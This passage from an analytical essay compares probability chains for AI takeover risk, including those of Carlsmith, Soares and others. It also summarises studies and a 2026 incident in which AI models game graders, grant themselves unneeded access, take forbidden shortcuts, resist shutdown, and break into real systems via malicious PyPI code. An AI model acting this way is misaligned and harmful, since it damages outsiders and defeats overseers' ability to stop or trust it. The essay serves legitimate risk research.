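| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 40% |
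| AI proves unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 2.6%. That figure covers only misaligned AI, and the blogger estimates about a further 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

The blogger's low total comes from optimism about alignment. The first three rows give an 8.1% chance that people build superintelligent agents and fail to align them, compared with 20.8% from Carlsmith's first three premises. The blogger is slightly more pessimistic about the later steps. The last two rows multiply to 32%, compared with 26% for Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5. The difference isn't surprising, since the blogger is considering superintelligence, while an APS system only has to beat the best humans at some important tasks. But somebody who saw only the two totals would probably guess that the blogger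 was more confident that people could fight back.

The chain has no separate row for seeking power. The blogger defines catastrophic misalignment as a situation in which building superintelligence by roughly current methods would kill or disempower everyone. Taken literally, this definition already includes AI winning, so the last two rows would add almost nothing. The blogger presumably means that the AI would be disposed to kill or disempower everyone if it could. On that reading, the chain works and seeking power belongs to the rows on alignment.

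Permanence has no row of its own either. Extinction hardly needs a separate premise about permanence, but disempowerment does, and the final row covers both. The blogger put the chance that AI could kill or disempower everyone at 70%, then raised it to 80% after learning that a model could probably run on an ordinary PC. With the other rows unchanged, this raises the total from 2.3% to 2.6%. The fourth row is less certain, since elsewhere in the review the blogger puts the chance of a shutdown at around 50%. Using that figure would make the total 3.2%.

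### AI that does enormous damage and still loses

Both Carlsmith and the blogger assume that there is a middle range of AI ability in which systems are strong enough to do enormous damage but people can still beat them. Bales's Goldilocks zone is a different range, in which systems can already gain power over people and still have a use for controlling them.

The assumption accounts for a large share of Carlsmith's probability. Carlsmith estimates a 13.5% chance that premises 1 to 4 are all true, and a 60% chance that premise 5 fails if they are. Together, these estimates imply an 8.1% chance that misaligned AI does more than $1 trillion of damage without permanently disempowering humanity by 2070, compared with a 5.4% chance that it does disempower humanity. Some of the 8.1% could be futures in which AI rules for a while and people recover, but Carlsmith mostly describes harmful failures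 that people contain, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure.

The blogger makes the same assumption in the row about near misses, and expects incidents larger than Chernobyl before any AI could take over the world. On Carlsmith's figures, an incident about a third more costly than Chernobyl would satisfy premise 4. Carlsmith therefore treats as a step towards catastrophe the same kind of disaster that the blogger treats as a chance to escape it. The two chains are consistent, because Carlsmith allows for escape in the next premise.

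Both totals would more than double without a middle range. If AI that did $1 trillion of damage nearly always went on to disempower humanity permanently, the probability of premise 5 might be 95%, and Carlsmith's total would rise to 12.2%. Without the chance of a shutdown after a near miss, the blogger's total would be 6.5%. These figures hold the other premises fixed, which may be too simple. AI systems that act only when they're sure to succeed might wait past 2070, which would lower the probability of premise 4.

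There are decent reasons to expect a middle range. Weaker systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when someone will catch them. Carlsmith thinks serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and even international bans. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. The blogger uses Chernobyl to make a similar point.

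The period when AI systems can do great damage but can't yet overpower humanity could be very short. If AI research becomes largely automated, systems might pass through this period before governments had time to react. Even slow progress doesn't guarantee a warning. Carlsmith notes that the understanding that lets a system see the benefits of power may be closely related to the understanding that lets it avoid getting caught. If so, dangerous systems might behave well until they could overpower humanity. Punishing a system for lying could make this worse, since it might learn to tell only the lies that nobody detects.

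People also have to act on the warnings they get. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a disaster useful as a warning would almost certainly come from a much less intelligent AI, so people might not respond by stopping superintelligence. Carlsmith offers the comparison of climate change, which was still getting worse in 2021 even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

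Current AI seems to be below the middle range. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems couldn't make humanity lose control, although AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. These incidents are evidence that some warnings arrive early, but we can't infer from them whether stronger systems will also produce early warnings.

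Carlsmith observes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on AI being able to take over very easily, by many different paths. An AI that can't do so has to weigh the risk of failing before it tries. An estimate of premise 5 averages over both cases. One estimator might think there is a 30% chance that AI skips the middle range and, having done $1 trillion of damage, wins 95% of the time. To reach Carlsmith's 40% overall, this estimator would have to think AI wins only about 16% of the time in the remaining cases. A second estimator could reach 40% by giving AI the same chance in both. Estimators should write down the two conditional probabilities and the 30% as well as the average, because evidence about the speed of AI progress would change the first estimator's 40% but not the second's.

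## Chains that fold the steps into one takeover premise

An estimate can also cover damage, overpowering and permanence with a single premise instead of giving each its own probability. Carlsmith does this in an appendix to the 2021 report, where three premises replace the original six. The first is that it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 (65%). The second is that it is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek unintended power than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (35%). The third is that deployed systems that would seek such power disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%). Multiplying the three gives about 4.6%.

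| Part of the argument | Six premises | Three premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APS systems become possible | 65% | 65% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 80% × 40% = 32% | 35% |
| Catastrophe follows | 65% × 40% × 95% = 24.7% | 20% |
| Total | 5.1% | 4.6% |

### Why the two versions differ slightly

The 32% in the second row includes the premise that people have strong incentives to build APS systems, which the shorter version leaves out. Carlsmith explains in a footnote that this omission is why 40% became 35%. Without strong incentives, fewer misaligned systems would look attractive enough to deploy.

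Carlsmith's numbers imply a 15% chance that safe systems are much harder to build when incentives aren't strong. In the six-premise version, incentives are strong in 80% of the futures where APS systems are possible, and safe systems are much harder to build in 40% of those, which gives 32%. To reach 35%, the other 20% of futures must add 3 percentage points, and 3 is 15% of 20.

The shorter version has a lower total than the longer one, 4.6% against 5.1%. It should have a higher total, because every future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, and some futures satisfy only the three. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or AI might take over without first doing $1 trillion of damage. To make the totals consistent, the 20% would have to be at least 22.6%. Carlsmith treats differences of this size as noise, so I wouldn't call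 this a serious mistake, but it does mean that the gap between the two totals shouldn't be treated as meaningful.

The rough agreement isn't much of a test either, because Carlsmith was aiming for consistency and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The appendix also restates the three premises optimistically, with a 35% chance that APS systems won't be possible, a 65% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build if APS systems are possible, and an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe if neither of these holds. This gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 100% minus the result of the original calculation.

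### Soares's 77%

Nate Soares gives the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Their product is 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's total. Most of the remaining 23% comes from the chance that advanced AI arrives later than Soares expects. If it arrives by 2070, Soares puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at about 10%.

The largest disagreement seems to be about the folded takeover premise, which Soares puts at 95% and Carlsmith at 20%. Soares also gave off-the-cuff estimates for the six premises, so we can see his numbers for the steps that the folded premise combines.

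| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APS systems become possible | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 2.3 |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 1.5 |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.1 |

Among the last three premises, the two differ most over whether AI that has done enormous damage would go on to disempower humanity permanently. They differ far less over whether AI would do that damage, and hardly at all over whether the result would be a catastrophe. The 20% and 95% figures alone don't show this. Soares's longer chain gives 69% instead of 77%, a difference Soares attributes to the multiple-stage fallacy, the tendency of long chains to produce totals that are too low.

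Carlsmith and Soares may also be thinking of different kinds of AI. Soares has in mind AI that can reason deeply enough to invent extremely dangerous technology, such as microscopic machines that spread through everyone's bloodstream and then kill them all at once. Carlsmith's APS systems need not be nearly so capable. Soares acknowledges that this substitution might explain part of the disagreement. The 95% therefore partly reflects an assumption about how capable the AI is, even though the premise's wording hasn't changed.

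### How narrow is the range of correctable disasters?

Soares's main reason for the high figure is that AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage could usually kill everyone too, because the range of ability between the two is narrow. A slight improvement in the quality of an AI's thinking might greatly increase what it can do. In an analogy that Soares admits is poor, a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a project that a million hours of work by fourteen-year-olds could finish. Even if AI developers spent years getting from the level of a rat to that of a monkey, they might pass the dangerous threshold in a weekend.

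In his replies to these comments, Carlsmith finds the point about children fairly convincing but doubts that it holds for technology in general. The first aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and it took years before any could cross the Atlantic. Similarly, an AI system with a nearly finished design for a powerful technology might be able to do something impressive with it, and people might notice.

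Whether the range is narrow depends on how much better each new AI system is than the last. Suppose the range of correctable disasters is two points wide on some scale of ability. If each new system is ten points better than the one before, there is a 20% chance that one of them lands in the range. Suppose also that a system in the range always causes a disaster, and that people then have a 50% chance of responding well enough to prevent a later takeover. The chance that people prevent a takeover this way is 10%, so if nothing else can stop it, the probability of takeover is 90%.

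Suppose instead that each new system is only one point better. Two systems then fall within the range. If people have a separate 50% chance of responding well to each disaster, they have a 75% chance of responding well to at least one, so the probability of takeover falls to 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show why two people could agree about what AI can do at every level of ability yet assign very different probabilities to the folded premise.

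Soares also expects people to waste any warnings. Covid-19 was in effect a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, but Soares didn't expect it to stop even the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith imagines a much worse warning, in which an AI system crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before governments stop it by switching off the internet. He thinks this could lead to bans on research, and even to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agrees that such a disaster might have this effect, but thinks the disaster itself is unlikely because the AI would need just the right level of ability.

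They disagree more about whether a disaster this large would happen than about how people would respond to it. Carlsmith was sympathetic to the argument for a narrow range, and said he had been considering revising premise 5 to connect trillion-dollar damage more closely with full disempowerment.

### Two premises and four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then considers how each premise could turn out to be false.

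The first premise is false if the science proves too hard or humanity bans the research. The second is false if the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable the ones that would. Humanity survives if any of these four things happens, so the calculation multiplies together the chances of each one not happening, as Bentham's Bulldog does with escape routes.

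The paper tries out several sets of numbers. Grouping them by premise shows how much of each estimate comes from the folded step.

| Imagined estimator | AI becomes extremely powerful | It then destroys humanity | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives each way out 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Has most faith in alignment | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Has most faith in a ban | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Gives each way out 10% | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |
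| Gives each way out 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

Cappelen and colleagues reject the last row as too optimistic and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Their second premise divides roughly into seeking power and overpowering humanity, since alignment concerns the systems' goals and oversight concerns whether people can stop them. Filling in all four numbers therefore separates two of the three claims, even though the argument has only two premises.

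The column for the second premise measures something different from Carlsmith's end-of-chain probability, although the first row's 25% is very close to his 24.7%. The 25% includes the chance that alignment fails, which Carlsmith deals with earlier in his chain. The response to a disaster also falls under a different premise. If AI does a trillion dollars of damage and governments then ban further research, Carlsmith's fifth premise is false. In Cappelen and colleagues' argument, the first premise fails instead, as long as the ban comes before AI becomes extremely powerful. Multiplying the 25% by the chance that people ignore such a warning would therefore count the effect of heeding it twice.

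"Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover AI that runs the world's governments but leaves people largely free in their personal lives. The prosperous humans who have no say in anything important could therefore count as survivors, whereas Carlsmith would call them permanently disempowered and give a 95% chance that this was an existential catastrophe. This disagreement doesn't show up in the numbers because it lies in the definition of "destroy".

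### How a long time horizon raises the estimate

Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years. They argue that every method of oversight has weak points, such as a tired human supervisor or a faulty off switch, and that small risks build up over time. Oversight therefore looks much less promising over thousands of years than it would over the period to 2070.

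Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that oversight fails and AI destroys humanity. The chance of surviving *n* years is then 0.999ⁿ, which is about 95% over 50 years but about 5% over 3,000 years. To have a 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years, people would have to reduce the annual risk to about 1 in 28,500.

This calculation assumes that the annual risk stays the same and that each year is independent of the others. Cappelen and colleagues expect new AI abilities to bring repeated periods of danger, which would lower the chance of survival. But the years might also be closely connected. If there is a 50% chance that researchers find a method of oversight that never fails, the chance of survival is at least 50% however long the period. I think the argument is strong against anyone who hopes to survive millennia of small annual risks, but weaker against someone who expects a lasting solution.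 In either case, an estimate for thousands of years isn't directly comparable with one that stops in 2070.

The four ways to survive also leave out recovery. The calculation treats humanity as destroyed once oversight has failed, so it has no row for a case where AI rules for ten years and people then overthrow it. The paper suggests adding an entry for other ways to survive, though. If the first estimator in the table gave recovery a 20% chance, the total would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

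### When "capable" means certain to succeed

Cappelen and colleagues call AI extremely powerful if it has the abilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. Such a threat can fail, so their calculation still includes oversight. Other chains define capability more strictly, so that a system is capable of permanently disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried.

With this definition, the premises might be that people can build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity (say 60%), that somebody does build it (90%), that some of it is misaligned (70%), and that some of the misaligned AI tries to disempower humanity (80%). Multiplied together, these give about 30%. The chain needs no premise about who would win or whether the disempowerment would be permanent, because an AI system that tried and failed to permanently disempower humanity wasn't capable of it.

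The first premise now includes the contest between AI and humanity, so it also depends on armies, computer security and whatever other AI systems people have on their side, even though it looks like a question about technology. If the estimator's 60% is really the probability of AI that would have a one in three chance of winning, the total should be about 10%.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. Evidence that AI can outperform people at hacking or research may be a good reason to expect systems that could win, but the chain requires systems that would win. Timing causes a similar problem. A system that would certainly have beaten the world in March might lose in December, after governments had deployed better defences. The premises therefore have to be about the same moment, or at least the same state of the world.

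### Superintelligence by definition

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines power-seeking, overpowering humanity and permanent disempowerment into one premise. To estimate the overall risk, a reader needs only the probability that somebody builds superintelligent AI and the probability that everyone dies if they do. Permanence doesn't need a separate probability because extinction is irreversible.

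We can fold Bentham's Bulldog's chain in the same way. Dividing the 2.6% total by the 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents gives a 2.9% chance for a claim that the book presents as almost certain. Those two figures alone don't show that most of the gap comes from optimism about alignment.

*The Problem*, a short statement of the case for extreme danger from AI, makes the assumption about capability explicit. It says that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. On that assumption, humans would seem to have poor odds in a fight against it.

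Even under this definition, humans might have help from AI systems that are nearly as capable and still do what people ask. A comment on *The Problem* argues that wildly superhuman AI will arrive in a crucially different world if AI roughly as good as humans at a broad range of skills exists for several years first. By then, people could have used the earlier systems to find security flaws, study alignment and watch for suspicious behaviour. But the earlier systems might also be misaligned, or might mainly speed up the development of more dangerous ones. Anyone who imagines superintelligence appearing in today's world is assuming that there will be no effective defence, and should state that assumption.

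### Estimating takeover directly

Some people estimate the risk without using a chain of steps. *The Problem* quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. Hinton said that a reasonable number to give governments would be a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, and in April 2024 he put the risk "of the existential threat" at more than 50%. Both could be true, because the first figure covers only extinction within 20 years, while the second has no stated deadline and may include outcomes in which people survive. Neither figure includes a separate estimate of how likely AI is to seek power or how likely people would be to stop it.

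Giving several direct estimates helps, provided the reader knows how they overlap. Suppose someone reports a 12% chance of AI takeover, a 10% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI arriving, and a 30% chance that humanity's future is irreversibly damaged. Adding these to get 52% would triple-count a takeover that quickly killed most people.

Dividing the 10% chance that most people die by the 12% chance of a takeover can also mislead, because the 10% may include deaths that no takeover caused. If 4 of the 10 percentage points are for wars that humans fight with AI weapons, only 6 come from takeovers, and the chance that a takeover kills most people is 50% rather than 83%. Even 50% is a minimum, because a takeover might kill most people after the ten years are over.

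If the 30% is made up of 12 points for takeover, 4 for those wars and 14 for other disasters such as a permanent human dictatorship, the estimator has counted every takeover as permanent. Someone who expected people to eventually reverse a quarter of takeovers should count only 9 points for them, which would bring the total to 27%.

### When folding is the better choice

Folding has two advantages. Carlsmith's three-premise version covers takeovers that do little economic damage, which the six-premise version leaves out. A folded premise also lets someone test an opinion without settling every detail. Cappelen and colleagues consider a reader who gives an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful. To keep the risk of destruction at or below 5%, this reader has to be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would save us if AI did become that powerful. The reader can judge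 whether that confidence seems reasonable without deciding how much of it rests on alignment and how much on oversight.

If one underlying cause affects all the later steps, it may be clearer to fold those steps together and split the estimate by that cause. Carlsmith's replies to Soares suggest making such a cause a separate premise. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI abilities grow very fast. An estimator might give misaligned AI an 85% chance of taking over permanently if growth is that fast and a 10% chance if it isn't, for an average of 47.5%. Each conditional estimate still covers all the later steps at once, but readers can see that the result depends mostly on the speed of progress.

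The same replies offer a sensible test: a step deserves its own premise if reasonable people can doubt it fairly separately from the others. Some predictions do combine separate events, such as winning the lottery shortly before being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Carlsmith thinks the case for AI catastrophe has at least three parts that people can doubt in this way: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die.

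By this test, an argument doesn't always need a separate premise that disempowerment would be permanent. Soares worries about AI that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon, and if it did, humanity couldn't recover. The shipping company's system could run the power grids for a month but couldn't make its own spare parts, so an argument about a system like that should estimate the chance of recovery separately.

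## Estimating whether misaligned AI would seek power

When an argument has a separate premise about seeking power, as in Hadshar's list, even a small attempt by a misaligned system to gain power satisfies that premise. For the shipping system, renting one server abroad is enough.

A premise that combines power-seeking with takeover requires a system that seeks enough power to displace humanity and succeeds. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith says that a rational takeover attempt depends on the system's ability to plan, suitable goals, and incentives that favour the attempt overall, which depend partly on its chance of success. Renting one server shows that a system can plan, but is little evidence about whether its goals and incentives would favour taking over the world.

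### Three claims about wanting power

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together when they discuss instrumental convergence. Applied to power, they are:

- Goal Realization: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control and this would be an existential catastrophe.

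Thorstad's example of the bank he wouldn't rob shows why Goal Realization doesn't establish Goal Pursuit. Goal Pursuit doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either, because it leaves open how much power an agent wants. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month but, like most people, finds world domination unappealing. Decades of collecting a salary would be strong evidence of Goal Pursuit but almost no evidence that he plans to rule humanity.

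Someone could therefore consistently give a 95% chance that some misaligned system will seek power and a 10% chance that one will seek that much power.

However, Thorstad's strongest claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is broader than a chain of premises requires. It covers a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's premise covers only some of the systems that people deploy. If one developer in fifty produced a system with catastrophic ambitions, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would be false as worded, but a system would still be trying to take over.

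### From misalignment to extreme ambition

The usual argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will deploy misaligned systems, and that such systems would go to catastrophic lengths to pursue their goals. Thorstad replies that only severely misaligned systems would do this. For example, a system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that the harm hardly mattered.

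Many AI systems have failed in milder ways. Researchers rewarded one program for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. Thorstad points out that many of these programs were very simple, and expects systems trained on most of human knowledge to make such mistakes less often. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why this would be wrong.

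That answer is good evidence that the model understands the moral problem, but weaker evidence about what a model would do partway through a long task.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that AI would seek power whatever its goals were. Thorstad focuses on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can switch itself off for good or walk into a room and settle in corner A or corner B. It values these three outcomes at 1, 2 and 3 points, in some order. In four of the six possible orders, its favourite outcome is in the room. Most orders therefore favour staying on, because staying on leads to more outcomes.

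Thorstad objects that the same kind of counting can support almost any conclusion. Suppose we add seven harmless outcomes in which the agent counts sheep forever, and give each of the ten outcomes a different score from 1 to 10. A sheep-counting outcome now scores highest in 70% of the possible orders. Unless engineers can make AI safe by telling it about these added outcomes, the number of outcomes is weak evidence of what an agent will do.

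Thorstad also doubts that shuffling values around is a useful model of how agents get them. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the street, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to choose one. The theorem also mainly concerns staying switched on, which an agent might want for a harmless reason, such as to keep saving whales.

### Tarsney's partial defence

The most careful reply to Thorstad's 2024 work on the theorems is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles between outcomes. The agent's goals are random, meaning that it is no more likely to value one outcome than another.

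Suppose one path lets an agent choose between A and B, while another lets it choose between A, B and C. If no agent values two outcomes equally, a third of agents like C best and take the more powerful path. The rest don't mind which path they take. If they toss a coin, half of them also take the more powerful path, so two thirds of all agents take it.

The result is stronger when extra power improves an agent's options in every direction, as more money or computing power might. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals would then choose more power with probability 1, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes.

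Real choices usually involve trade-offs, which make power a worse guide to behaviour. Suppose an agent can either rule out one of three outcomes, leaving a 50% chance of each of the others, or raise the chance of one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other two would rule out the one it hates, while an agent that wants only one outcome would prefer the 60% chance. We can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

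Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome they want. Most agents with random goals would be tempted to try, unless their prospects were already very good or trying would mean giving up too much. This partly supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. In Tarsney's example, each friend in a group ordering pizza has absolute power over the toppings because the others would go along with any suggestion.

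Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and allows that they might predictably have values that make them reluctant to seek power. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about how well training controls AI systems' goals. Thorstad's objections are a good reason not to give extreme power-seeking a 95% probability based on these arguments alone, but they don't justify lowering it to 2%, because a claim that nobody has established can still be quite likely.

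### Does training produce the intended motives?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what its developers wanted or what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) would reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers made them conflict.

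They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
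| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests. On average, it shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferences, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

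These results support the claim that training can produce the wrong objectives, which in Carlsmith's chain belongs to the premise that aligned systems are harder to build. But a system can pursue a high score without seeking power. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeking system might, in an extreme case, try to seize the reward process, but a broken promise in a coding task doesn't test whether it would. The study is therefore a reason to assign a higher probability to the misalignment premise, but not to the power-seeking premise.

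### Do AI systems take power when it helps them?

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models manage a simulated Linux computer, with 2,800 tasks in total. One task was to create an account that let an auditor read certain files. A model counted as seeking power if it also gave itself administrator access that the job didn't require.

An automated judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it kept starting tasks that nobody had assigned yet, which looks more like confusion than power-seeking. The reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge considered harmless, so they may have missed some cases.

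The result also depends heavily on what counts as power-seeking. Partway through, the researchers sent the models an emergency order to stop, with the correct security code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of the orders. Both doubted that the order was genuine. Azarm and colleagues include resisting termination in their definition of power-seeking, but they scored these refusals separately. A model that suspects fraud may only be trying to be careful, but it would still be disobeying an engineer who needed it to stop.

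*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to run out of credits, and the model could either ask for an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval. Across all versions of the tasks, models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts.

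When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure, so that models couldn't complete the task within the rules, forbidden shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 attempts (1.9%) to 37 in 210 (17.6%). In the blocked version of the cloud task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. The researchers found no direct evidence that any model was planning coherently against its users.

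Experiments show that instructions can affect how often models avoid being shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept answering between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers explicitly told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

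Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the models stopped resisting. Thorstad accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, but notes that the task involved no significant harm, let alone an existential catastrophe.

The standalone premise can be likely even if tests find low rates of power-seeking, because it requires only one misaligned system to seek power once. If such systems sought a little power in 1 out of 200 tasks, independently each time, there would be a 99% chance of at least one case in 1,000 tasks. A premise that, unlike Carlsmith's, sets no minimum size for the power-seeking should therefore get a probability close to 100%. It is harder to estimate how much power the systems would seek.

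### When Claude broke into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The model's task in each test was to attack a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

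Claude Mythos 5 went the furthest. It planned to publish malicious code on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and wait for its target to install it. It needed an email address to open an account there, so it looked for a phone number to register one and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email service and published the code, which 15 outside systems installed. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

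This is a clear example of instrumental convergence. The model's task was only to find a secret, but money, accounts and access to other people's computers were useful for that, so it sought them. The incident is better evidence for Goal Pursuit than the simulated studies are, because it involved real systems.

Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning about whether the targets were real. It found no attempts to conceal evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goals beyond the assigned task in the four cases, though it had studied only three of them in depth. The assessment also leaves out a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that incident.

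### What this implies about extreme ambitions

None of these tests offered a model control over humanity, so they provide little direct evidence about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But the Mythos 5 incident weakens one of Thorstad's reasons for doubting it, that capable systems understand why harming people is wrong. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the code to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated, and continued.

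Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, while the original model had clearly said the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. GPT-4o's refusal to spread tumours is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a system can give the right moral reason and then convince itself not to apply it.

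Clear evidence did change Mythos 5's behavior, however. When Anthropic replayed part of the incident with an added line stating that the server was on the public internet, the model never continued the original upload, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A system indifferent to harm would have had no reason to stop. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

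The incidents should therefore make us more confident that AI systems will sometimes harm outsiders while pursuing a narrow task. They are weaker evidence that these systems will have catastrophic ambitions, because a system can be reckless in pursuing a small goal without seeking power over people.

### Updating one premise or the whole estimate

Suppose an estimator starts with the probabilities in the second column below. Each probability assumes that people have deployed misaligned AI and that the claims in the rows above it are true. The other columns show two ways of responding to the incidents.

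| Premise | Before the incidents | They show only minor power-seeking | They also suggest greater ambitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some systems seek power | 80% | 96% | 96% |
| Some seek enough to disempower humanity for good | 40% | 33% | 50% |
| They overpower humanity | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The loss is permanent | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Total | 7.2% | 7.2% | 10.8% |

In the third column, the estimator is more confident that AI will seek power, but the total hasn't changed. The extra cases are all minor, so a smaller share of power-seeking is catastrophic, and the chance that some system seeks enough power to disempower humanity is still 32%. Raising the first row while leaving the second at 40% would wrongly increase the total to 8.6%.

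Someone who estimates takeover at 7.2% in a single premise can't update its parts separately. After reading about the break-ins, they might double the estimate to 14.4% because the news is alarming. In the split chain, power-seeking alone could justify that increase only if the chance that some system seeks enough power to disempower humanity rose from 32% to 64%. Even if that chance were 100%, the total would be only 22.5%, because people would still have the same chance of stopping the systems or recovering later.

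An estimate that combines power-seeking with later steps doesn't force anyone to overreact to evidence of power-seeking, but it makes overreaction harder to notice. *AI Survival Stories* helps somewhat by separating four ways humanity could survive. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat instrumental convergence as a challenge to alignment, so evidence of power-seeking should lower the chance that alignment saves humanity but needn't change the chance that oversight does.

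An incident can sometimes also provide evidence about whether AI could overpower humanity. Mythos 5 got into a company's database, but PyPI removed the malicious code within an hour. These facts are evidence about the model's hacking ability and people's defences, so an estimator should use them to update the overpowering premise separately from the power-seeking one. Evidence of recklessness might even lower the probability of the overpowering premise, since if a system makes careless attempts, people are more likely to catch it before it is strong enough to win.

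## Estimating whether AI could overpower humanity

Whether a bid for power succeeds depends on how capable the AI is, what it controls and who tries to stop it. Anyone estimating the chance of success assumes that some misaligned systems seek enough power to disempower humanity, and estimates the chance of a later recovery under a separate premise.

### What an AI would need

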